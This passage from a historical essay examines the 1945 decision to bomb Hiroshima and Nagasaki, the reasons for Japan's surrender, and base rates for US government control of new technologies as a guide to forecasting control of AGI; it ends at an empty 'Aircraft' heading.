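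The most serious alternative was to change the surrender terms. Roosevelt had demanded unconditional surrender in 1943, and Japanese leaders feared this would end the emperor's throne. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, asked Truman on 28 May to promise that the throne would survive. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and told Grew to consult Stimson, Marshall and Navy Secretary James Forrestal.

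When they met the next day, Stimson agreed with the idea but said the timing was wrong. He could not explain why, because some people in the room were not allowed to know about the bomb. Grew's diary mentions only "certain military reasons, not divulged". After the war Stimson said he had worried that a concession would look weak during the hard fighting on Okinawa. Malloy doubts this, since no account from the time mentions Okinawa and the battle was no secret. He thinks Stimson wanted to wait until he knew how the bomb would fit into diplomacy with Japan.

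The postponement did lasting damage because American leaders spent the next few weeks planning for the bomb and the invasion without deciding which surrender terms they would accept. The secrecy that had let Groves work so fast also kept the government's best-informed diplomat on Japan out of the discussion. When Stimson pressed for a promise about the emperor in July, James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, opposed it, as did Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state. Others in the government feared that softer terms would invite Japan to bargain and would prolong the war. The declaration did not mention the emperor, and historians still disagree about whether a promise would have brought an earlier surrender.

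No one seems to have advocated waiting for the Soviet Union to attack Japan. American planners knew that the attack was coming and thought it might help. General George Lincoln, an Army strategist, wrote on 4 June that Soviet entry combined with an American landing, or the threat of one, might convince Japan that its position was hopeless. Truman wrote of Soviet entry in his Potsdam diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." The first landing was planned for 1 November, so there was time to see whether a Soviet attack would be enough. But officials were far from certain that it would be, as the historian J. Samuel Walker emphasises, and some were not eager for Soviet help. Truman consulted Marshall through Stimson at Potsdam, and Marshall was unsure whether that help was still necessary. Stimson privately believed that the bomb would be enough. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, two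 days after Hiroshima.

### The dissenters

Most of the open opposition came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, directed by the physicist Arthur Compton. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* mentions that Szilard took a memorandum to Byrnes without success. The opponents' other documents all came after 6 June, by which time Truman had heard the Interim Committee's advice.

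| Document | What the writers wanted | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June | A demonstration on a desert or barren island, and international control | Compton sent it to Stimson with his own doubts; an aide summarised it for Stimson on 26 June |
| Bard's memorandum, 27 June | A preliminary warning to Japan | The same aide gave it to Stimson on 28 June |
| Szilard's petition, 17 July | Published surrender terms, and attention to the danger of an arms race | Truman never saw it |
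| Chicago poll, July | A count of the scientists' opinions | Compton received the result; the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it in 1948 |

The physicist James Franck chaired the committee behind the Franck Report, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and expected the arms race to begin in earnest by the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated. They thought a surprise attack would make international control much harder to achieve, and doubted that its military benefits would outweigh the harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) identifies a race with the Soviet Union as their main concern. That race did follow, and their ten-year estimate proved too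 cautious, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the report.

Stimson already had a panel of scientific advisers, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, and its reply of 16 June effectively settled the matter. The panel could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reproduced in Ptak, 2008). The four members were physicists making a judgement about Japanese politics, and Oppenheimer later admitted that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

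The Science Panel (1945) did share one of the dissenters' worries. It advised telling not only Britain but also the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting their suggestions on cooperation. On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended only that Truman tell Stalin at the coming conference. Truman decided to do so, but by then Soviet spies had already reported on the project.

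Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, was the most senior official to dissent in writing. He wanted to warn Japan so that the United States could keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made this case to Truman in person. Another historian, Barton Bernstein, replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

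About 68 scientists signed Szilard's petition, which left open military use of the bomb but asked that Japan first hear detailed surrender terms. Truman had left for Europe by the time they finished it.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist in the laboratory, poll its scientists on how the United States should use the new weapons against Japan. About 250 received the question and 150 answered. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported that 15 per cent wanted whatever use would be most effective militarily. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in the United States. The remaining 13 per cent chose one of two other options.

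In the poll, 72 per cent of the scientists favoured some kind of demonstration. But a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on a real target, and some of those who chose it may have accepted an attack much like the one on Hiroshima. The poll therefore shows that few of these scientists wanted unrestricted use, but not how many opposed what the government was about to do.

### The order of 25 July

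Air Force commanders did not want to use the atomic bomb on a city without written authority. On 22 July Marshall, who was at Potsdam, asked his deputy Thomas Handy for a draft order. Groves wrote the draft and Stimson approved it. On 25 July Handy signed the order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic bombers in the Pacific.

Spaatz had orders to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed the crew to see the target. Further bombs would follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Malloy thinks officials almost certainly discussed the order with Truman, but Truman never signed it or any other order to use the bomb. The Office of the Historian notes that the wartime Quebec agreement also required British consent. Britain gave its consent after the Interim Committee had recommended dropping the requirement.

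The order to use the bomb went out the day before the Potsdam Declaration, so the bombing would go ahead unless someone cancelled it. The order also covered every later bomb, so nobody in Washington had to make a separate decision about Nagasaki.

Wellerstein considers it unclear whether Truman understood that there would be two attacks within days. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram that gave dates of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type", meaning the plutonium design, and about 24 August for the next. The telegram did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which was due at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb.

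After weather delays, an American crew dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, killing at least 70,000 people immediately. On 9 August another crew set out to drop the plutonium bomb on Kokura but had to abandon that target and bombed Nagasaki, killing at least 39,000 people immediately. Many more died later in both cities, and the historian Richard Frank puts the total between 100,000 and 200,000. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if it had kept tight control of the bombs instead of leaving their delivery to Groves.

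### Truman stops the bombing

On 10 August, after Japan offered to surrender on condition that the emperor kept his powers, Groves told Marshall in a memorandum that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule. The Air Force could use it after 17 August, depending on the weather. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President".

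That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, now commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but Wellerstein finds that Groves was doing everything he could to get the third bomb ready quickly.

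Planning continued after the halt. On 13 August, General John Hull and one of Groves's officers discussed by telephone whether to save further bombs for targets that would help troops land in Japan.

### What Truman understood

On 25 July, the day of the order to Spaatz, Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Yet the order listed four cities full of civilians. Bernstein and Frank think Truman either did not understand the weapon or was deceiving himself.

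Wellerstein believes that Truman meant what he wrote but was wrong. He traces the mistake to the argument about Kyoto. Stimson had presented Kyoto as a different kind of target from the rest, so Truman thought he had chosen a military target over a civilian one. Publishers Weekly's review of the 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* also mentions as evidence that Stimson's notes never show him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement for Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

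Truman's letter to Senator Richard Russell on 9 August also fits this reading. He wrote that he regretted the necessity of "wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary, as if it had not yet happened. The date complicates this reading, because Stimson had briefed Truman the day before on the scale of the destruction at Hiroshima, although Wellerstein says Truman had not yet received a detailed report. Stimson had also complained to him about the killing of civilians in air raids on 6 June, in a meeting that also covered the atomic bomb. Truman therefore had enough information to ask how many civilians would die. Wellerstein's explanation is that he was incurious about nuclear matters and rarely questioned his advisers. That is plausible, although Truman could have deceived himself even in a private journal.

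Truman later claimed far more control over the decision than he had exercised. In a speech he drafted for journalists in December 1945, he said he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" at Potsdam, after prayerfully considering it with Stimson. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) comments that he took more responsibility than the historical record supports. He had agreed to a plan that others had made, and his one contribution to the targeting was to support Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list. In the early 1960s Groves scoffed at writers who imagined that Truman had ordered the attack in a formal paper.

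### A choice, momentum or rivalry with Moscow

The traditional defence is that Truman used the bomb to avoid an invasion and save lives. Stimson set it out in a 1947 magazine article, and historians such as Robert Maddox still support it. Saving lives was certainly a motive. Groves mentioned American lives in his April memorandum, and the scientific panel wrote of an obligation to help save them. Officials also had good reason to think that Japan would fight on. Intercepted telegrams showed its foreign minister rejecting unconditional surrender, and Japanese troops were massing on Kyushu, where the Americans planned to land. But Stimson's account depends on officials having weighed the bomb against an invasion, and nobody has found a record that they did. They might have done so at the meeting of 18 June, where Truman reviewed the invasion plans and heard a range of casualty estimates, but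 the minutes record no discussion of the bomb.

Bernstein argues that Truman "never questioned" the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes the president's decision as one "not to override previous plans". On this account, the momentum of existing plans explains why there is no signed order and why the dissenters had so little effect. This also fits the CERN Courier's observation that few people at Los Alamos asked whether to continue once Germany was close to defeat, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

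The momentum toward using the bomb could be resisted. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, and Truman stopped the third bomb. Each succeeded because he had the authority to intervene and wanted to. Nobody with comparable authority tried to stop the first two attacks.

Alperovitz thinks rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered most. He argues that senior officials knew Japan would probably surrender if the United States softened its terms and the Soviet Union entered the war. In his view, they used the bomb anyway, largely for the leverage it would give them over Moscow. There is good evidence that they wanted that leverage. In May Stimson compared the bomb and American economic power to a "royal straight flush" and called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy. Truman told a former ambassador to Moscow that he wanted to delay the meeting with Stalin until after the test. When he read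 the test report at Potsdam, he said it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

The evidence that officials thought the bomb unnecessary is much weaker. On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, Forrestal was still writing to Truman about who should command the invasion of Japan. Four days later, Army intelligence thought Japan might keep fighting. The timing is also a problem for Alperovitz, because the Los Alamos planners had chosen Japanese cities as targets long before Truman began worrying about Stalin. Bernstein's view, that the effect on Moscow was a "bonus", fits these facts better.

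Alperovitz and Sherwin are more convincing when they argue that Truman made "a real decision" among different kinds of diplomacy and war. He and Byrnes had other drafts of the Potsdam Declaration and chose to leave the emperor out, and rivalry with Moscow may have made them less willing to slow down. The best reading is that officials made real choices about the terms they would offer Japan, but went ahead with using the bomb on an assumption that almost all of them shared.

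### From having the bomb to using it

The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test in New Mexico. It was already at war with Japan, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and was already firebombing Japanese cities. Its officers had drawn up a list of targets before anyone knew whether the plutonium bomb would work. Most of these conditions would be absent if a government acquired a decisive weapon in other circumstances. For example, by the time the United States had hydrogen bombs, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons of its own.

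The bomb's use also depended on whether officers needed permission before each attack. Under the order of 25 July, they could drop each bomb as it became ready, and anyone who objected had to persuade someone very senior to intervene. After 10 August they needed Truman's permission, which he had not given when Japan surrendered on 14 August. New Books Network's *The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises Wellerstein's view that Truman came to believe nobody should ever use the bomb again.

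## Whether the bombs ended the war

Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima and six days after the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. People who compare AI with the bomb usually assume that the bombs ended the war. The Japan Times' *Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (2005) credits the journalist Murray Sayle with breaking a general consensus around this view in 1995, although a US government survey had already rejected it in 1946.

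Japan had lost the war by the summer of 1945, but its leaders had not surrendered. "True defeat and surrender are two different things," the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes, because surrender requires a political decision. So whether the bombs ended the war depends on what changed the minds of the few men in Tokyo who made that decision.

### What Japan's leaders were counting on

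The Supreme War Council could make a decision only if all six of its members agreed. They were Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Army Minister Korechika Anami, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, General Yoshijiro Umezu and Admiral Soemu Toyoda.

In June an imperial conference had approved a plan called Ketsu Go. According to Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Japanese leaders reasoned that the Americans would have to invade, probably on the southern island of Kyushu, and that if Japan killed enough of them, the United States would negotiate instead of insisting on unconditional surrender.

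Japan's leaders also hoped that the Soviet Union, which had a neutrality pact with Japan, would mediate. Togo asked Moscow to receive Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, as the emperor's envoy. Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, kept asking what terms Japan would offer. Togo could not tell him, because the government had never agreed on any.

So Japan's leaders needed the Americans to invade and the Soviets to stay neutral. By the evening of 9 August, the atomic bombs had put the invasion in doubt, and the Soviet Union was at war with Japan.

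### From Hiroshima to the Soviet attack

News of enormous damage at Hiroshima reached Tokyo on 6 August, and radio monitors picked up Truman's statement that an atomic bomb had caused it. Japan had its own bomb programme, so its officers knew that such a weapon was possible and how hard it was to make the fissile material. The army would not accept Truman's claim without an investigation. Toyoda thought the Americans could not have many such bombs, or that world opinion might stop them from using more.

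According to the Foreign Ministry records that Burr summarises, Togo advised the cabinet on 7 August to surrender on the terms of the Potsdam Declaration. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, finds only one source for this advice, the postwar testimony of the cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu. Togo's memoirs do not mention it. Whatever Togo proposed, the cabinet agreed only to send investigators to Hiroshima and to protest through the Red Cross and Swiss diplomats. Straight after the meeting, Togo cabled Sato, telling him to get an answer from Moscow immediately.

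On 8 August the emperor told Togo that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that he wanted it to end as soon as possible. Togo and Suzuki agreed to call a meeting of the Supreme War Council, but it could not meet until the next morning because some of the military leaders had other commitments.

Sato had an appointment with Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, at five that afternoon Moscow time. He expected a reply about Konoe, but Molotov handed him a declaration of war. Soviet tanks crossed into Manchuria less than an hour later. Sato's telegram to Tokyo never left Moscow, and his government heard about the war from a news agency at about four in the morning.

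### The emperor's two interventions

When the council met on 9 August, Togo wanted to accept the Potsdam terms provided that the Allies preserved the imperial institution. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, it would conduct any war crimes trials itself, and the Allies would not occupy the country. News of the Nagasaki bomb arrived while they were arguing, and Hasegawa finds that it had no effect on the discussion.

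That afternoon Anami told the cabinet that the Americans had a hundred atomic bombs, could drop three a day and might hit Tokyo next. In fact their next bomb was more than a week away. His claim did not change anyone's position, including his own.

Suzuki had meanwhile told the emperor's closest adviser, Koichi Kido, that the council favoured all four conditions, and Kido at first accepted this. Konoe and others then persuaded Kido that the Allies would treat such an offer as a refusal. The emperor later came to agree, which Frank considers arguably the most critical moment of the process.

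Late that night the leaders met before the emperor in the palace bomb shelter. Umezu insisted that the army could still strike a heavy blow against an invasion, and that the Soviet attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan. Suzuki asked the emperor to break the deadlock, and the emperor chose the offer with one condition.

Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist who presided over the Privy Council, had rewritten that condition so that the offer of 10 August excluded any demand that "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank reads this as an attempt to give the emperor a veto over an occupation's reforms.

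Byrnes replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander. Anami and his allies wanted to refuse, and the cabinet was still divided on 13 August. The next morning the emperor intervened again and asked the leaders to accept. That night a group of middle-ranking officers seized the palace and looked for the recording of the emperor's surrender broadcast. Anami killed himself, and the coup failed because neither he nor the other senior officers supported it.

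The emperor's broadcast on 15 August did not use the word "surrender". Japan's senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia announced that they would not comply, and Tokyo could not be sure for several days that they would obey. Truman had also been unsure of the outcome. A British telegram published by the National Security Archive shows that on 14 August, hours before he received notice of the surrender, he was considering a third atomic attack.

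### How many people died

Estimates of the deaths at Nagasaki range from 35,000 (Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*) to 75,000 (the upper figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki — 71 years later*, 2016). At least 70,000 people died at once in Hiroshima, and in 1946 American and Japanese researchers put the city's death toll at 90,000. Warbird Forum, a personal history site, reports that a later city survey collected the names of 88,800 people who were in Hiroshima at the beginning of August 1945 and died before the end of the year. Frank's range for the two cities together, 100,000 to 200,000, covers most of these figures.

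Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because the destruction made an orderly count impossible, as UCLA's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll* explains. The estimates also cover different periods. Some count only immediate deaths, some count deaths through the end of 1945, and some include people who died years later, when nobody could be sure that the bomb was the cause. Even a list of names may leave people out, because some households probably had no survivors to report the deaths.

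The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, with a force of about 21,000 tons of TNT compared with about 15,000. It killed fewer people because mountain ridges shielded part of the city, whereas Hiroshima lay on a flat delta.

These deaths did not in themselves persuade Japan's leaders to surrender. Conventional fire raids had killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days before Hiroshima, and the government had not changed its policy. Hasegawa argues that the leaders would have sacrificed millions more to preserve the emperor's position. If the bombs influenced their decision, it was mainly for some reason other than the number of people killed.

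### The case for the bomb

The historian Sadao Asada and Frank both think the bombs mattered more than the Soviet attack. Their best argument is that Japan was waiting for an invasion, and a country with atomic bombs might not need to land any troops. Suzuki told American interrogators in December 1945 that the council had kept to its plan until the bomb fell, and then concluded that the Americans would no longer try to invade. Frank writes that without an invasion to fight, the military leaders had nothing left to offer but national suicide.

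Asada adds that the bomb gave the military a respectable reason to stop fighting. He also points out that on 8 August, before either had heard of the Soviet attack, the emperor and Suzuki were talking about ending the war.

The army's first reaction to the Soviet attack also supports this case. General Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army staff, had always said that Japan could not continue the war unless the Soviets stayed out of it. When they entered the war, he drafted a plan to fight on under martial law, and Anami approved it.

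But the Japanese government kept to its old policy after Hiroshima. Togo was still waiting for a reply from Moscow, and the emperor's remarks of 8 August do not show that he had given up on Moscow either. He spoke of bargaining for better terms, and Hasegawa points out that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet Union.

Suzuki's testimony is also less clear than it looks in English. Japanese uses the same word for "bomb" and "bombs", so he may have meant both attacks, and the second came after the Soviet declaration of war. The army also did not share his view. Its planners thought the Americans could hardly use atomic bombs on a battlefield where the two sides were close together, and they kept preparing to resist an invasion.

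### The case for Soviet entry

Hasegawa believes that the Soviet attack mattered more because it removed the last alternative to the Potsdam terms and gave Japan's leaders a reason to hurry. They feared that a communist power would abolish the monarchy, so they wanted to surrender to the Americans before the Soviets could claim a share in the occupation. On 13 August Suzuki refused Anami's request for a delay. According to a popular Japanese history, he warned that the Soviets would take Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, and that Japan had to end the war while it could still deal with the United States. This is strong evidence if Suzuki said it, but the book cites no source.

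Some officers later supported this view. Toyoda said in 1949 that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. Kawabe's diary is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. On 7 August he recorded that the reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. Two days later he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that he had misjudged them. When an interrogator asked him in 1949 whether the bombs or the Soviet attack had been more decisive, he could not give a definite answer.

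Hasegawa also relies on timing. The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the news from Manchuria. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Suzuki had already ordered a meeting for that morning, 9 August. Hasegawa replies that the council needed a new summons and that the speed of the summons shows how urgent the Soviet attack was. The council would probably still have met that day without the attack, but nobody can know what it would have decided.

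Hasegawa concedes that it is difficult to document how the Soviet attack influenced the emperor. Japan's leaders hardly mentioned the Soviet Union in their discussions after 9 August, which he explains as denial by men ashamed of having trusted Moscow. They may well have been ashamed, but their silence is poor evidence for his explanation, since it would fit equally well if they had cared little about the Soviets.

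### Blockade and the failing defence

The political scientist Robert Pape puts less weight on either shock and more on Japan's military decline. He argues that Japan's leaders surrendered once they no longer believed they could defend the home islands, and that civilian suffering had little influence on their decision.

Japan was in a desperate state. The blockade had cut food imports to almost nothing and stopped organised shipping between the islands. Rice production had been 10 million tons in 1942, and by November 1945 the government expected only 6.4 million for the coming year. About half the population lived in areas that could not feed themselves, and the railways were the only means left of moving food in bulk. On 11 August the American bombers were ordered to give priority to attacking them. The emperor said that he had lost faith in Ketsu Go, the plan to defend the home islands,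 and complained that the beaches near Tokyo were not ready.

But Japan was growing stronger on Kyushu, where its plan most needed strength. American planners had expected six field divisions there on 1 November, and by August there were already fourteen. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might not outnumber the defenders. In May, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion. The Japanese generals had good reason to think that the Americans would suffer very heavy losses in a landing. Japan's military decline explains why it would have had to surrender eventually, but not why it surrendered in mid-August, because the decline had been under way for a long time.

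The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. The best argument for this is that the blockade would soon have left Japan unable to feed its people.

Bernstein has shown that the Survey's own evidence does not support its conclusion, and Asada and Hasegawa agree. The intercepted telegrams are also evidence against it. In July, Sato suggested that Japan accept unconditional surrender if it could keep the imperial house, and Togo rejected even that. The Survey's date is also doubtful, because Japan's vice army minister had estimated that the country had enough food to fight for up to another year.

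### What the emperor told different audiences

The emperor gave different reasons to the nation and to the armed forces. In his rescript (a formal imperial message) of 15 August, he told the public about the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union. Two days later, he told the forces that the Soviet attack was a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. The table, which draws on Hasegawa and Frank, lists these messages with the other main statements.

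| Date | Speaker and audience | The atomic bomb | The Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 August | Emperor to the imperial conference | Only in one second-hand account | Not mentioned |
| 14 August | Emperor to senior officers | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| 15 August | Emperor to the nation | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 15 August | Cabinet statement | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| 15 August | Suzuki on the radio | Mentioned | Mentioned |
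| 17 August | Emperor to the armed forces | Not mentioned | Mentioned |

Asada and Frank can cite the message to the nation in support of their view, and Hasegawa can cite the one to the forces in support of his. Neither message is good evidence of the emperor's private motives, because officials wrote both to persuade people to accept a decision he had already made. Sakomizu drafted the first and asked a subordinate to draft the second, but nobody knows why each omitted the reason given in the other.

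The two messages may differ because they had different audiences. Frank observes that commanders overseas understood little about atomic weapons, which would have been of doubtful use against their scattered armies, while the Soviet attack threatened them directly. He therefore argues that bombing and the fear of revolt at home did most to bring about the emperor's decision to surrender, while the Soviet attack did most to make the overseas commanders obey it. This explains the two messages better than a single cause would.

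### Two shocks in three days

The effects of the bomb and the Soviet attack are hard to separate because historians have little evidence of how Japan's leaders would have responded to only one of them. The leaders knew of the bomb but not the attack for less than three days, between Hiroshima and the news from Manchuria. They spent that time waiting for their investigators to report and for Moscow to reply. News of Nagasaki then came within hours of the news of the Soviet attack, so they debated the surrender terms with all three events in mind.

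The bombs and the Soviet attack also reinforced each other. Japan's leaders could have endured more atomic attacks while they waited for Moscow to mediate if the Soviets had stayed neutral. Without the atomic bomb, the Japanese army could have been surer that the Americans would launch the invasion it was preparing for.

The reasons the leaders gave don't help much either. On 12 August Yonai called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they let the government end the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home. He said this fear was his real reason for wanting peace. Frank lists similar worries from Konoe, Kido, Togo, Anami and several others, and the emperor referred to conditions at home in both his rescripts. For some of these men, the bombs and the Soviet attack were at least partly an excuse to end the war.

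The bombs and the Soviet attack together probably explain why Japan surrendered in mid-August. It is much less clear whether either alone would have brought surrender by 1 November, the date set for the American invasion. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have been enough and the two bombs alone would not. Bernstein also thinks Japan would far more likely than not have surrendered before November once the Soviets attacked, but he assumes the blockade and heavy conventional bombing would have continued. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that Frank still disagreed with Hasegawa about the relative importance of the bombs and the Soviet attack, though both held Japan's government and emperor ultimately responsible for what happened.

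If Japan had surrendered without the atomic bombs, the death toll might not have been lower. Frank estimates that more than 300,000 Japanese, most of them noncombatants, died in northeast Asia after the war ended, in Soviet captivity or while fleeing. In a longer war, the Soviet Union might also have occupied part of Japan, and attacks on the railways could have caused a famine.

### An enemy that could not reply

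Even if Asada and Frank are right about the bombs, the United States used them on a country that was close to defeat and had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. American officers still doubted that the bombs would be enough. On 12 August Army intelligence advised Marshall that atomic bombs would not have a decisive effect in the next 30 days if Japan chose to fight on. The United States expected to produce only seven more before November.

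At most, the events of 1945 show that a new weapon may hasten the surrender of an enemy that is already losing and cannot strike back. They give little reason to expect the same result against a country with working industries, strong allies or a similar weapon of its own.

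## How often governments have controlled powerful new technologies

The atomic bomb is a single case, so anyone who uses it to predict what will happen to AI needs to know how often governments controlled other powerful new technologies. Two studies have counted how many important innovations the US government controlled when they first worked. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and the share of those cases with a given outcome the base rate.

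### A count of 27.5 innovations

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* (Woehlke 2024) uses a list of important innovations since 1880 compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. It counts a technology as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it just before it first succeeded. Some technologies had several developers, so Woehlke allows fractions. The electronic computer of 1943, for example, counts as one third under US control.

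By this measure the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28 per cent. The table also gives the shares for the groups Woehlke compared. The ranges in the last column come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula that treats each technology as a separate random draw. Woehlke did not calculate them.

| Group | Under US government control | Share | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
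| All innovations | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 5.4 of 15.5 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peace | 2.3 of 12 | 19% | 6–48% |
| High cost | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Lower cost | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% | 10–46% |

The ranges overlap too much to tell whether war or high cost makes any difference. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because the technologies are not a random sample and several of the labels are debatable.

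The comparison between war and peace is also nearly a comparison between the middle of the twentieth century and the years before and after it, because Woehlke counts the two world wars and the Cold War as wartime. Something else about that period could explain the difference in rates, although many of the government's wartime projects did have an explicit military purpose. Woehlke used the two rates to estimate that the rate for AGI might be 20 per cent if the next ten years are peaceful and 30 per cent if the United States and China spend them in a cold war.

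A technology counts as high-cost if its developer spent a share of the economy that would be worth more than a billion dollars today. Because frontier AI is expensive, Woehlke suggests counting each high-cost case three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31 per cent

Woehlke offers the factor of three only as a rough suggestion, and the choice matters little. The rate is 28 per cent without weighting and 38 per cent if the cheaper innovations are ignored. A single disputed label can matter more, since the weighted rate would fall from 31 to 25 per cent if one of the three high-cost projects under government control turned out to be private.

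These rates might also be out of date. Woehlke finds a peak in government control around 1945 but no obvious decline since the 1880s. The American share of the world's research has shrunk, which should leave the US government with fewer inventions to control. The Congressional Research Service reported that this share, measured by spending, fell from 69 per cent in 1960 to 31 per cent in 2020. Woehlke thinks the 69 per cent figure comes from a misread diagram, and estimates a smaller fall, from 52 to 39 per cent, among seven large economies.

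### Five reference classes

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects 35 American innovations and sorts them into five classes, each with something in common with advanced AI.

| Class | How an innovation qualified | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1 per cent of US GDP | 78% |
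| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Has both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Has many uses across the world economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | A historically significant American model with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

A project counts as government-led here only if the government decides when development starts and stops and also acquires the result for its own use. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of a finished AI model would not be enough, and neither would an unused presidential power to halt training.

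The Institute also built a tool that combines the classes. It estimates how much each feature, such as high cost or dual use, raises or lowers the chance that the government leads a project, then applies these estimates to advanced AI. If every class counts equally, the tool gives a 59 per cent chance that the government leads an advanced AI project, with a 90 per cent range of 21 to 88 per cent. A plain average of the five shares would be 52 per cent.

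Most of the government-led projects were consortia of laboratories or contracts with private firms. A participant in the Institute's forecasting workshop pointed out that none involved nationalising a company. Military or intelligence agencies controlled about 77 per cent of the government-led projects, on a simple average of the classes.

### Why the counts disagree

The two overall figures, 28 and 59 per cent, are far apart, although the range for the second includes the first. They are not independent, because Anderson-Samways compiled the data behind both.

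Different definitions of control probably do not explain the gap. The Institute's definition looks stricter than Woehlke's, so it should give a lower figure if the definition made much difference. The definitions do affect how the Manhattan Project is classified. Woehlke treats the people who worked on it as government employees, so the bomb counts as an in-house project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney compare the project to a consortium, which is more accurate because private firms such as DuPont built and ran its plants.

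The choice of countries probably explains more. Woehlke's list includes the automobile, which German engineers invented in 1886, and correctly records it as a case without US government control, but the US government had little chance to control an invention made in Germany. The Institute left out innovations from abroad, which removes many such cases. It also removes chlorine gas and sulfur mustard, so the data don't show how other governments behave.

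Both counts depend on when each invention is dated. The aeroplane scores zero on Woehlke's list because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but during the Second World War the government decided most of what American aircraft factories built. Woehlke admits that the list is inconsistent, with some entries dated to a scientific breakthrough and others to the first working product. AI has the same ambiguity. Researchers described artificial neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s with little government direction, but a government could still take control just before somebody builds AGI.

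The estimate of how often governments take control depends most on the choice of reference class. Few organisations other than governments have spent 0.1 per cent of American GDP on one project, so a list of megaprojects is mostly government projects. AI is unusual among them because private investors are already paying for it. The class of past AI developments has the opposite weakness, since most of those models were cheap and had no military importance at the time.

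Nobody has shown which reference class is right, so a reasonable starting estimate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. After seeing the Institute's figures, the eleven forecasters and policy experts in its workshop gave an average probability of 34 per cent that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold.

A count also reduces each technology to one number at one moment. Four histories better show how control changed over time and who eventually used the technology.

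### Aircraft

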